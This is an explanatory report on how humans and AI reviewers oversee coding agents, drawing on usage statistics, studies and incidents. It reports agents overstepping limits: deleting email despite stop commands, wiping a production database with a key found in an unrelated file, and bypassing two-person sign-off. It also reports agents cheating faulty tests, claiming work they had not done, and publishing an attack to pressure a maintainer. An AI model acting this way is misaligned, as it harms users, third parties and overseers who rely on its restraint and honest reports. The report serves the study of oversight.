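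Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. A careful reviewer could have the same approval rate, because most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic says. If 5 in every 1,000 prompts asked for something dangerous, someone who refused only those five would approve 99.5%. At a 97% approval rate, users refuse 30 prompts in every 1,000. Those 30 might include all five dangerous ones, or users might be refusing at random and catching about 3% of the dangerous prompts. Only a test with planted commands, like the one with 1,053 testers, can show how many dangerous commands people let through.

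The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts a task, so they do not approve everything out of habit. But a plan gives them more to disagree with, and a user may reject one because she prefers another approach, not because she has spotted a danger. The web designer would probably reject a plan that changed the look of her client's checkout page, but a plan for the repair she wanted might never mention the file that exposed customers' addresses.

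Users' settings are better evidence that many would rather not be asked. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command. Another 43% allow anything that runs through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. The 97% figure covers only actions that still prompt the user.

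Users who turn off prompts may still read all the agent's changes before publishing them, or give it a disposable copy of the project. Many users also have colleagues who check their code, and the statistics do not separate these users from those who work alone. Having colleagues does not seem to make the prompts less tiresome, though. Anthropic says that the software company Gusto adopted automated checks because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass permissions. All these figures come from the same announcement as the 1,053-tester study, and Anthropic's case for automated checks rested partly on the weakness of human review.

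### Reviewers who approve more over time

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined whether individual reviewers became more lenient over time. They studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents to public GitHub projects. These people wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. The researchers compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

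Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. These rates are not comparable with Claude Code's 97%, because a reviewer on GitHub can also request changes or comment without giving a verdict. About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving and 28% became less so. The change looks larger between the first and last tenths of each reviewer's reviews, with approvals rising from 27.9% to 42.4% and requests for changes falling from 11.2% to 5.6%.

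They also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code, down from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the number of words in those comments fell by about 28%.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations:

- **Justified trust.** Reviewers learned from experience that the agents' code was usually good.
- **Workload.** A growing backlog pushed them to let more changes through.
- **Habituation.** After many harmless changes, they began approving by reflex.

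The median time between a proposal and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may indicate a backlog. But slower reviews were not clearly more likely to end in approval.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. However, better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write. They did not measure code quality directly, and they acknowledge that all four main agents received updates during the period.

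Approval of the agents' code rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly changed with the date, which suggests that steady improvement in the agents was not the whole explanation. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. Approval could still have risen with experience either because reviewers had good reason to trust the agents or because approving had become a habit. Telling these apart would require counting the faults in the code they approved.

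The sample covers only public projects with at least 100 stars and people who kept reviewing. The rise was statistically clear for only one agent, GitHub Copilot. The study does not separate reviewers who had assigned the agent's work themselves from those who had not. To the extent that reviewers were checking work someone else had requested, the results suggest that a second reviewer's attention may also decline. One remedy the researchers propose is rotating reviewers, which a lone user cannot do.

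### What people write about supervising agents

Logs record what people clicked, but not whether they were happy with the arrangement. Ma and colleagues examined 73,093 Reddit posts about OpenClaw and identified in each one something the writer valued, such as affordability or control, and whether the writer got it. Writers got what they valued in 54.6% of posts, but this share depended heavily on which consequence of using the agent the post described.

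| What the post described | Posts | Writer got what they valued |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76.1% |
| Whether the agent did the task, and how well | 18,646 | 67.7% |
| Money and other resources used | 6,955 | 34.7% |
| Effort of watching, checking and managing the agent | 1,914 | 29.4% |
| Actual or expected harm to data or systems | 1,026 | 10.7% |

The pattern is partly due to the categories, because people who mention the effort of supervision are usually complaining, while people who mention a finished task may be pleased or disappointed.

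About two-thirds of posts about approval steps and other points of human intervention described a benefit the writer got, but the complaints are more informative. Ma and colleagues closely read 240 excerpts and distinguished gates, which are limits the user sets in advance, from records she can check afterwards and requests she must answer while the agent is working. Requests caused most of the trouble. One user kept getting permission prompts for steps he had already told the agent to take. Another ran the agent on a machine without a screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared. By contrast, one user kept a single rule for outgoing messages, "nothing sends without a human," and had only that one decision to make.

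In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched more widely for cases where an agent handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, most of them about coding tools or running language models, and used a language model to pick out 4,367 posts that reported such a failure. These posts described 6,623 separate failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories.

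The most common complaint (15.4% of instances) was that the agent kept running without making progress. The next most common were that it ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%), departed from the expected course of work (11.5%) or reported work it had not done (10.3%). Users complained 276 times that an agent had taken a consequential step without asking, and 81 times that it had asked needlessly. These counts don't show which problem is more common, because people are more likely to report a deleted folder than an unnecessary prompt.

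Mittal and colleagues tested how much such a bias affected their counts. They gave each of 73 experienced users short descriptions of failures in five categories and asked whether anything similar had happened to them. The table compares some of the answers with the Reddit counts.

| Failure | Instances on Reddit | Survey participants who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Running on without progress | 1,017 | 11 of 17 |
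| Exposing private information | 163 | 1 of 14 |
| Deferring to the user despite contrary evidence | 90 | 15 of 17 |
| Excessive flattery or apology | 89 | 13 of 16 |
| Bypassing a security control | 88 | 5 of 17 |

The two measures were essentially uncorrelated across all 23 categories (0.03), so the Reddit posts are useful for learning what can go wrong but not how often.

The survey also misses failures that people didn't notice. Participants expected more serious kinds of failure to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between ratings of seriousness and noticeability. These ratings were impressions, and people who had experienced a failure tended to rate it as less serious than people who had not. But the exposed addresses on the designer's site would fit the pattern. She would have nothing to post about or report in a survey, and neither would the shop's customers until someone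 misused the file.

### Reports of damaged files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) traced damage done by coding agents back to its causes. They analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. In 158 reports, harm had occurred, such as a wiped drive or a leaked password. The others demonstrated an attack or described a weakness that could lead to harm.

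Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt told the user too little to judge the action. A few cases involved both. Mistakes by the model contributed to 168 cases, and failures in the harness, the software that carries out the model's commands and is supposed to limit them, contributed to 218. A case could have several causes, so these counts overlap and don't show how much of the blame belongs to each cause.

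People sometimes turned off a protection because it got in the way of legitimate work. One person disabled delete protection in the coding tool Cursor so that the agent could delete duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The collected reports probably understate users' part in the damage. GitHub's issue pages supplied 205 of the 290 reports, and people mostly use those pages to report faults in a product, not their own mistakes. Zhong and colleagues also excluded cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action, which removes many of the errors users make when delegating. Cases in which human review worked are missing too, because someone who read a prompt and refused a disastrous command would have had no damage to report. Where a report gave the information, 83% of users had noticed the harm immediately, but damage that nobody noticed had little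 chance of entering the collection.

### An agent that would not stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research for Meta's superintelligence effort according to Fortune (2026), asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she agreed. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

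Yue's real inbox was far larger. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, she explained that its size had triggered compaction, in which software condenses a long conversation to fit the amount of text a model can handle. The agent lost her instruction to wait in the process. A screenshot shows her asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then telling it to stop three times in the next three minutes. It kept issuing commands to delete old email, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. It is unclear how much she lost. Yue wrote that she watched the agent delete her inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page says that it attempted to delete emails.

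Yue gave the agent the task, stood to gain from it and was the only person checking. But she was an expert, noticed the problem almost at once and wanted the agent to stop. She had no way to stop it from her phone, and a second person reading the same messages would have had no more power to do so.

A setting that prevented the agent from deleting anything might have worked, because it would not have depended on the agent remembering an instruction. Zhong and colleagues found instructions lost the same way as Yue's in 28 of their 290 reports. Yet when Mittal and colleagues asked people what they would change after a failure, those who had experienced one most often said they would give new instructions.

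### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations for car rental firms. The agent was supplied by Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway hosted the database.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion, which took nine seconds, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was working in a test environment and ran into a problem with login credentials. It looked for another access key, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. PocketOS had created the key to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete data. Railway's system carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, and it kept the backups on the same volume.

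Nobody had the role of auditor when the deletion happened. PocketOS had an earlier chance to prevent it, when it created and stored the key. A second engineer could have asked what the key allowed, but Railway's website gave no warning, so that engineer might easily have made the same assumption. A confirmation step on Railway's side would have been a more independent check because the agent could not have skipped it, provided the agent could not have given the confirmation itself.

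The harm spread to people who had no part in these decisions. The next morning, customers came to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct reservations from payment records and emails. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the data has since been restored.

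Crane had reason to emphasise other companies' failings, and had already contacted lawyers when he wrote his account. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* notes that he blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. He also published what he called the agent's confession, in which it listed the rules it had broken. A language model can produce such a text whether or not it reflects what led to the deletion, so the confession is weak evidence of the cause.

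### A syllabus deleted over lunch

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages, and Claude deleted a year of his constitutional law lecture notes and his current syllabus. He later recovered the files through Dropbox, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* (November 2026). Baude wrote that the deletion happened while he was at lunch (Karpenko, 2026, *Чикагский профессор рассказал, как его подставила нейросеть Claude*).

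Baude, the only reviewer, had left the room, which is understandable because agents are less useful if someone has to watch them work. It would also be unreasonable to expect a professor to find a second reviewer for page numbers. He needed a copy that would survive the mistake, and he had one in Dropbox, whereas PocketOS lost its latest backups along with its database. Copies help with only some kinds of harm, however, and one would not have made the addresses on the designer's site private again.

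### An attack on a maintainer

In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw under the name MJ Rathbun proposed a minor performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library and had not asked an agent to do anything, closed the proposal. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about his supposed prejudice, according to another post by Willison (2026). The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* describes how the agent went through his earlier contributions to build a case that he was a hypocrite. At that point nobody had claimed responsibility for the agent.

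Its operator then came forward anonymously. He apologized to Shambaugh's side and described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software without human intervention. The Decoder reports that he claims he neither commissioned the post nor read it before publication. If that is true, he deliberately left the agent without an auditor. An anonymous account is hard to check, though, and 404 Media notes that people had posed as AI agents on a social network meant for agents.

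Shambaugh was in effect the second reviewer. He gained nothing from the agent's success, he could refuse its code, and his refusal held. But his authority covered only the matplotlib project, so he could not stop the agent from publishing an article about him elsewhere.

The article could also have weakened Shambaugh's independence as a reviewer, because a maintainer who expects a public attack after each refusal has a reason not to refuse. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he describes the article as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

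### Failures with a second person present

Other incidents happened in organisations where more than one person could check the work. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 incidents from two public databases. One involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which was fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated access. Amazon required two people to sign off on changes to live systems, but the engineer's permissions allowed Kiro to act without a second person. According to the paper, Kiro bypassed the requirement and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours.

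In other cases, someone may have checked the work and missed the errors. Wang and colleagues include a report by the consulting firm Deloitte, which cost A$440,000 and contained fabricated research and quotations that nobody caught until after publication. 404 Media reported that the news site Ars Technica had published quotations invented by AI in an article about Shambaugh's dispute, and withdrew the article. Consulting firms and news sites usually have someone other than the author read a text before publication, but a second reader who checks the argument and style and assumes the quotations are real will miss the same fault as the author.

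We cannot tell from these cases whether lone users have more accidents than people with colleagues. Public databases contain the incidents that attracted attention, and Wang and colleagues found that incident reports rarely record details such as approval requirements. A fair comparison would need the number of accidents and tasks for each group, and nobody knows how much work either group gives to agents.

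One of their cases closely resembles the designer's. An agent on Lovable, a service for building apps, wrote access-control code that "allows the people it should block". The fault went unnoticed and ended up in more than 170 apps. A second reviewer who tested an app only as an authorised user could also have missed it, but would have had a much better chance of finding it by trying to get in without permission.

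## Tests of AI reviewers in place of a second person

An AI model could test the designer's site as a stranger would, at any hour and for very little money. That would give her a second opinion, but the agent that wrote the code might run on the same model, and even models from different companies learn from much of the same text. An AI reviewer's value depends on how good it is at reviewing and how often it misses the same problems as the agent that wrote the code.

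### A model that checks its own work

Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, asked 11 models to convert short programs from Python 2, an old version of the language, to Python 3 without changing what they did. Some of the programs contained traps, such as 5/2, which gives 2 in Python 2 but 2.5 in Python 3. On the 20 programs with traps of this kind, the models changed the program's behaviour in 262 of 660 attempts. In a separate request, the researchers showed each model the original program and the conversion, without revealing that it had written the conversion, and asked whether the two behaved the same. The models approved 83 of their 262 faulty conversions, or 31.7%.

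That is close to the 30% miss rate in the earlier worked examples, but few individual models were near the average. Six approved none of their own faulty conversions, and the other five approved between 21% and 100%. In one case, the model that approved all of them wrote that the two versions of Python divide differently, but that the program behaved the same because it used the same division symbol. The model that made the most errors caught all of them, so how well a model writes code may be a poor guide to how well it reviews code.

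A model could also score 0% by rejecting every conversion, right or wrong. About a third of the errors disappear if 2 and 2.0 count as the same result. Many of the models were small or already old in 2026, so the wide spread in scores is more informative than the average.

### Starting a new session

A model that reviews its work in the same conversation can see the reasoning that led to it, and may defend the result. In fresh-session review, the same model starts a new session without that conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether this helps. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 programs, tutorials and scripts for talks, then planted five errors in each. The same model reviewed them in several ways.

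| Review by Claude | Planted errors found | Comments that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Once, in the same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| A second time, in the same conversation | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| In a fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% |

The review in a fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the old session. Compared with a single review in the old session, it found about as many errors and raised fewer false alarms, but the overall difference could easily be due to chance.

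That last conclusion depends on the exclusion of one of the three runs of single same-conversation review. Song excluded it because 92% of its comments appeared word for word in the program that had written the results file, so they may not have been Claude's own unedited output. With that run included, the fresh session's advantage would have been statistically significant.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer at OpenAI that shares a model with the AI writer. The reviewer is a version of the company's coding model, Codex, with extra training in code review. It can read the whole codebase and run programs, and it checks every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code. It commented on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote alone. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on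 code written by people.

In a separate test on known faults, the reviewer found a larger share of the faults in human-written code than in Codex's code. This could be because the reviewer and Codex share blind spots, or because the faults in Codex's code are harder for anyone to find. An earlier AI reviewer had found the known faults and people had confirmed them, so the test could not include faults that both had missed. Trębacz and colleagues judge the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code. They also chose to let it miss some faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that is often wrong.

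### Bringing in a different model

Cross-model review uses a different model from the one that did the work. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave the same 30 items to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two of Google's Gemini models. No single reviewer was clearly better than Claude in a fresh session, but combining two reviews helped.

| Two reviews | Planted errors found by at least one |
|---|---|
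| Claude in two fresh sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude in a fresh session, and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

Replacing one of Claude's two reviews with one by GPT-5.4 raised the share of errors found by 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0). But on the 29 items where the mixed pair could be compared with two reviews by GPT-5.4, the mixed pair did only about 4 points better, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may just have been better at finding these errors. The experiment had only one reviewer at each level of ability, so we can't tell from it whether the gain came from using a different model or a better one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored lower overall than Claude did when reviewing its own work.

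Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, including 65 that both missed. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors. From these counts, the error correlation r is estimated at roughly 0.31.

These figures come from one run of each reviewer, and Claude's run was by far the best of its three. In other combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30% to 43%. Song also excluded 14 sessions in which the other models had crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output. A program matched comments to the planted errors, partly by looking for Korean keywords. Most of Claude's reviews in that run were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found.

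### When review makes the work worse

A different reviewer can also do harm. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running in Codex, write and review solutions to 116 programming problems. The table shows how many of the final programs passed hidden tests.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
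| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's failing programs and broke 5 that worked. GPT-5.5 repaired 3 of Claude's failing programs and broke 13 that worked. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for finding medians with a rewrite that failed the tests.

Claude's greater skill on these programming problems explains much of this, and none of the reviewed combinations beat Claude working alone. GPT-5.5 also gained 12.9 points by reviewing its own drafts, so most of the 18.1 points it gained from Claude's review may not have required a different model. The two cross-model results, 89.7% and 82.8%, each differed significantly from the same writer's unreviewed work, but the difference between them was not statistically significant.

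The set-up also made damage more likely. Reviewers could not run the code, and they had to hand in a complete program even if they found no fault. A reviewer that only lists problems cannot break anything directly, but the designer could break something by acting on a false alarm. Song attributed 187 of the cross-model reviewers' 1,995 unmatched comments to the reviewer's own assumptions. Most of these wrongly claimed that some feature or tool did not exist.

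The reviews cost between 12 and 25 cents per problem. At that price the designer could afford one for every change, so the time she spent deciding which comments to believe would matter more than the money.

### How researchers measure shared errors

Some of the best-known figures on shared mistakes between models do not measure r. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In one set of results, covering 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. In another, covering 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random guessing.

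Agreement can differ widely from r. Suppose two models each get 30 of 100 questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 9 questions. They might choose the same wrong answer on all 9, in which case agreement is 100% although r is 0. If they instead fail on the same 30 questions but choose different wrong answers on all of them, agreement is 0% although r is 1.

Agreement on wrong answers matters to someone who asks two models the same question and trusts the answer if both give it. It is much less useful for judging a reviewer that can only pass or fail a piece of code, because two reviewers that both pass the same fault have always given the same wrong answer. How often both miss a fault matters more in that case, and this depends on r.

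Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that also takes the models' accuracy into account:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer, right or wrong, based on the probability each assigns to every option. Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, so raw agreement would make them look more alike than they are. For pass-or-fail verdicts from two equally accurate reviewers, the measure equals r if one ignores how confident the models were. With more than two possible answers, it can differ from r because two different wrong answers count as disagreement.

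Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. Both research teams found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, a user who chooses the two best models available may get two good reviewers that miss mostly the same errors.

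### Newer measurements

Kohli's panel of nine AI judges provides a direct measurement of r, the correlation between two reviewers' errors. It averaged 0.39 across pairs of judges and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, and the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions about how sentences relate to each other; independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults and r is 0.39, the second catches about 13 of every 30 faults the first missed. With independent errors, it would catch 21.

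Other tasks have given higher correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between different models' forecasting errors. In most of the comparisons in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors in single estimates of unknown quantities correlated at about 0.9 when the estimates came from the same model and about 0.6 when they came from different models. These correlations concern the size and direction of numerical errors, so they cannot be used directly in the formula for missed faults. They do suggest that using a different model reduces the overlap in errors but leaves much of it.

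Adding more models runs into the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right, but a user without an answer key could not have known which one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models and found that correlations between pairs understated how often all the models failed together. On open-ended problems in mathematics, coding and science, the actual rate was 2.5 to 8.3 times higher than the correlations implied.

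*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that different company names are weak evidence that models are independent, and that users should measure the overlap in the faults they miss again whenever a model changes. The designer has no practical way to do this. She would need a collection of faults like those in her own work, with a record of which ones each model missed, and she does not know about the faults that everyone has missed.

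### Cheating that spreads between agents

The measurements above come from models that worked separately. If agents can see one another's work, one may use another's bad solution as an example. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The agents were told not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly.

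Vaid tested more than 20,000 agents in 17 experiments. In those with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents working alone cheated, as did 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" and 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could have copied an accepted cheat.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer that used the same GPT-5.6 model as the workers approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The model could therefore recognise cheating almost every time as a reviewer, even though it often cheated as a worker. But the cheats stayed in the shared record, nearly all marked "rejected", and 59 of the 172 workers that saw them went on to cheat. Rejecting bad work may not be enough if the next agent can still read it.

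In most of these experiments, a program labelled code "accepted" after checking only that it passed the visible tests. The designer did something similar when she approved the checkout page after one successful purchase. If she later asks another agent to build a second shop from the same code, that agent may take her approval to mean the shortcut is acceptable. Even among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when they read that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted.

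New sessions seem to reduce cheating. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Warnings also helped if they came early. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, but only 12 did after an honest agent had pointed out the faulty test. In another experiment, where the cheat had already been accepted, 82% cheated despite the warning.

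All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results are therefore better evidence of how readily cheating can spread than of how often it starts in ordinary use.

### An opponent for a single judge

Debate gives a lone judge an AI whose role is to object. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a form of debate. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the proposer also defended its answer to the judge without a critic.

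The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. In those three pairs, the judges approved wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right ones hardly any more often. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so a user could get most of the benefit from a single critique.

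Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at this. Those judges also checked the answer far less often once a critic had spoken, and treated its objection as one more opinion to summarise. The explanation is plausible but not well established, because it rests on only five pairs.

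It does fit the designer's case. A critic that gave her the web address of the exposed file would help her more than one that only called her code "insecure", because she could open the address in a browser where she was not logged in and check the claim in a few seconds, without reading four hundred lines of code. But unlike her, the judges in these experiments were not going to invoice anyone for the work they judged.

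### AI support in breast cancer screening

The strongest evidence from practice comes from medicine. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast cancer screening. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could make the second reading unnecessary for most women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women, half of whom had AI-supported screening.

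In that group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, examinations scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
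| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, and the rest from Gommers and colleagues. The trial's main measure was cancers that appear between screenings, because they include those the readers missed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 of these cancers with AI support and 93 without, and a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work. The AI-supported method met the researchers' standard for being no worse, which allowed for a rate of these cancers up to 20% higher. The difference between 82 and 93 could be chance, so the trial does not prove that AI reduced their number.

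The radiologists in MASAI could see the software's marks, so their judgement was not independent of it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the AI's results from the radiologists while they read the images. In that trial, one radiologist and the AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists did. AI can therefore replace a second expert in some settings, either as an aid to the remaining expert or as a separate reader.

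A lone user with an AI reviewer lacks much of what made this work. A trained radiologist still read every woman's images, and presumably had nothing to gain from calling them clear. The risk score determined which women got a second radiologist, so a tired reader could not skip that step. Many screening programmes also settle difficult cases in a meeting or through arbitration, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes. And the AI was examining images of patients, not the work of another AI whose blind spots it might share.

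The researchers also followed the women for two years and learned which cancers screening had missed. Records like this let people test new software before relying on it. On past mammograms, a newer version of the program used in MASAI gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for an older version. An update may also change the model that reviews the designer's code, but she has no set of past cases for comparing the versions.

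### A reviewer the user can overrule

Even at OpenAI, the AI reviewer only gives advice. It examines every change whether or not the author wants it to, but authors changed nothing after nearly half of its comments. Many of those comments were probably wrong or unimportant, but others may have been right and hard to verify. In a talk, also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) recalled dismissing comments and realizing only after an hour's work that Codex was right. The designer may not spend that hour while her client is waiting. Trębacz also said that people at OpenAI were starting to rely on the review as proof that code was safe.

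The designer has even more control, because she decides whether a review happens, which model does it and what it looks for. OpenAI's reviewer accepts instructions to report only the most serious and certain faults, and she could reasonably use that setting to avoid trivial comments. She could also ask only whether customers can pay, and get an accurate answer that doesn't mention their addresses.

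She can also keep asking AI reviewers until one approves her code. Suppose three reviewers with independent errors would each approve her unsafe code 30% of the time. If she publishes only when all three approve, the code gets through 2.7% of the time. If she publishes when any one approves, it gets through 66% of the time. Independent errors therefore lower the risk to her customers under the first rule but raise it under the second, and she can change the rule after reading the verdicts.

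## Tests of agents that ask, stop or refuse

If the web designer brings in a reviewer after the work is done, she can ignore what they say. The agent can prevent harm earlier by asking her when it is unclear what she has authorised, stopping when she tells it to, and refusing to do something that would harm other people. Asking and stopping keep her in control, so they protect her customers only as far as she wants to. Refusing can protect customers from her decisions, but it takes away some of her control.

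### Deciding when to ask

Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, gave ten models 156 short scenarios, each with a user's instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model had to choose one of four responses:

- act, if it has enough permission and information
- ask for permission, if the action is clear but the user should approve it first
- request a missing fact, such as which of two files with the same name the user means
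- refuse for some other reason, for instance because the action is harmful

Most scenarios came in pairs meant to differ in only one respect. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The agent proposes moving a thumbnail image to the trash in one version and deleting it permanently in the other.

When the user had not requested the action, the share of trials in which the models acted fell by 78 to 100 percentage points across all ten models. Among the three computer science students who labelled the scenarios, votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%. Making an action irreversible lowered the models' rate of acting by 17 to 63 points. Whether other people would see the result made little difference to how often most models acted, which is a worrying sign for third parties, although each comparison drew on only three families of scenarios.

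This may affect users more than it affects the models. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. The students most wanted the agent to ask first when it emailed a professor (4.65 on a five-point scale), and they also trusted it least on that task. Checking a final assignment before submission had higher stakes but didn't get the same reaction. The students also regretted actions they hadn't approved, even when they rated the result a success. Because only one task involved email, the study can't separate the effect of having an audience from the effect of being unable to take the message back.

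A model's score on such a test can be misleading. Pochampally wrote a simple rule based on certain words, and it agreed with the students on 69% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. But the rule's decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs, so most of the differences that should have mattered had no effect on it.

The form of the question also affected the answer. Pochampally presented the same decisions in five equivalent ways, for example with the options in a different order, in fewer words, or with no list of options. The share of trials in which the model chose to act varied by 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B. A vendor could therefore make the same model look cautious or bold by changing the test's wording.

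### Asking less when there is work to do

In those tests the models only judged an action that someone else had proposed. Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks for the models to carry out with simulated tools. The models could ask the user a question at any point, but every model asked less often than it had chosen to when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose judgements had matched the students' most closely, chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but ended only 4.2% of its tasks with a question.

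The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unknown. In the tasks, the model had to work out the action for itself, and nothing mentioned permission. But people normally use agents this way. If the designer tested her agent by describing a risky action and asking what it would do, she could easily overestimate how often it would check with her.

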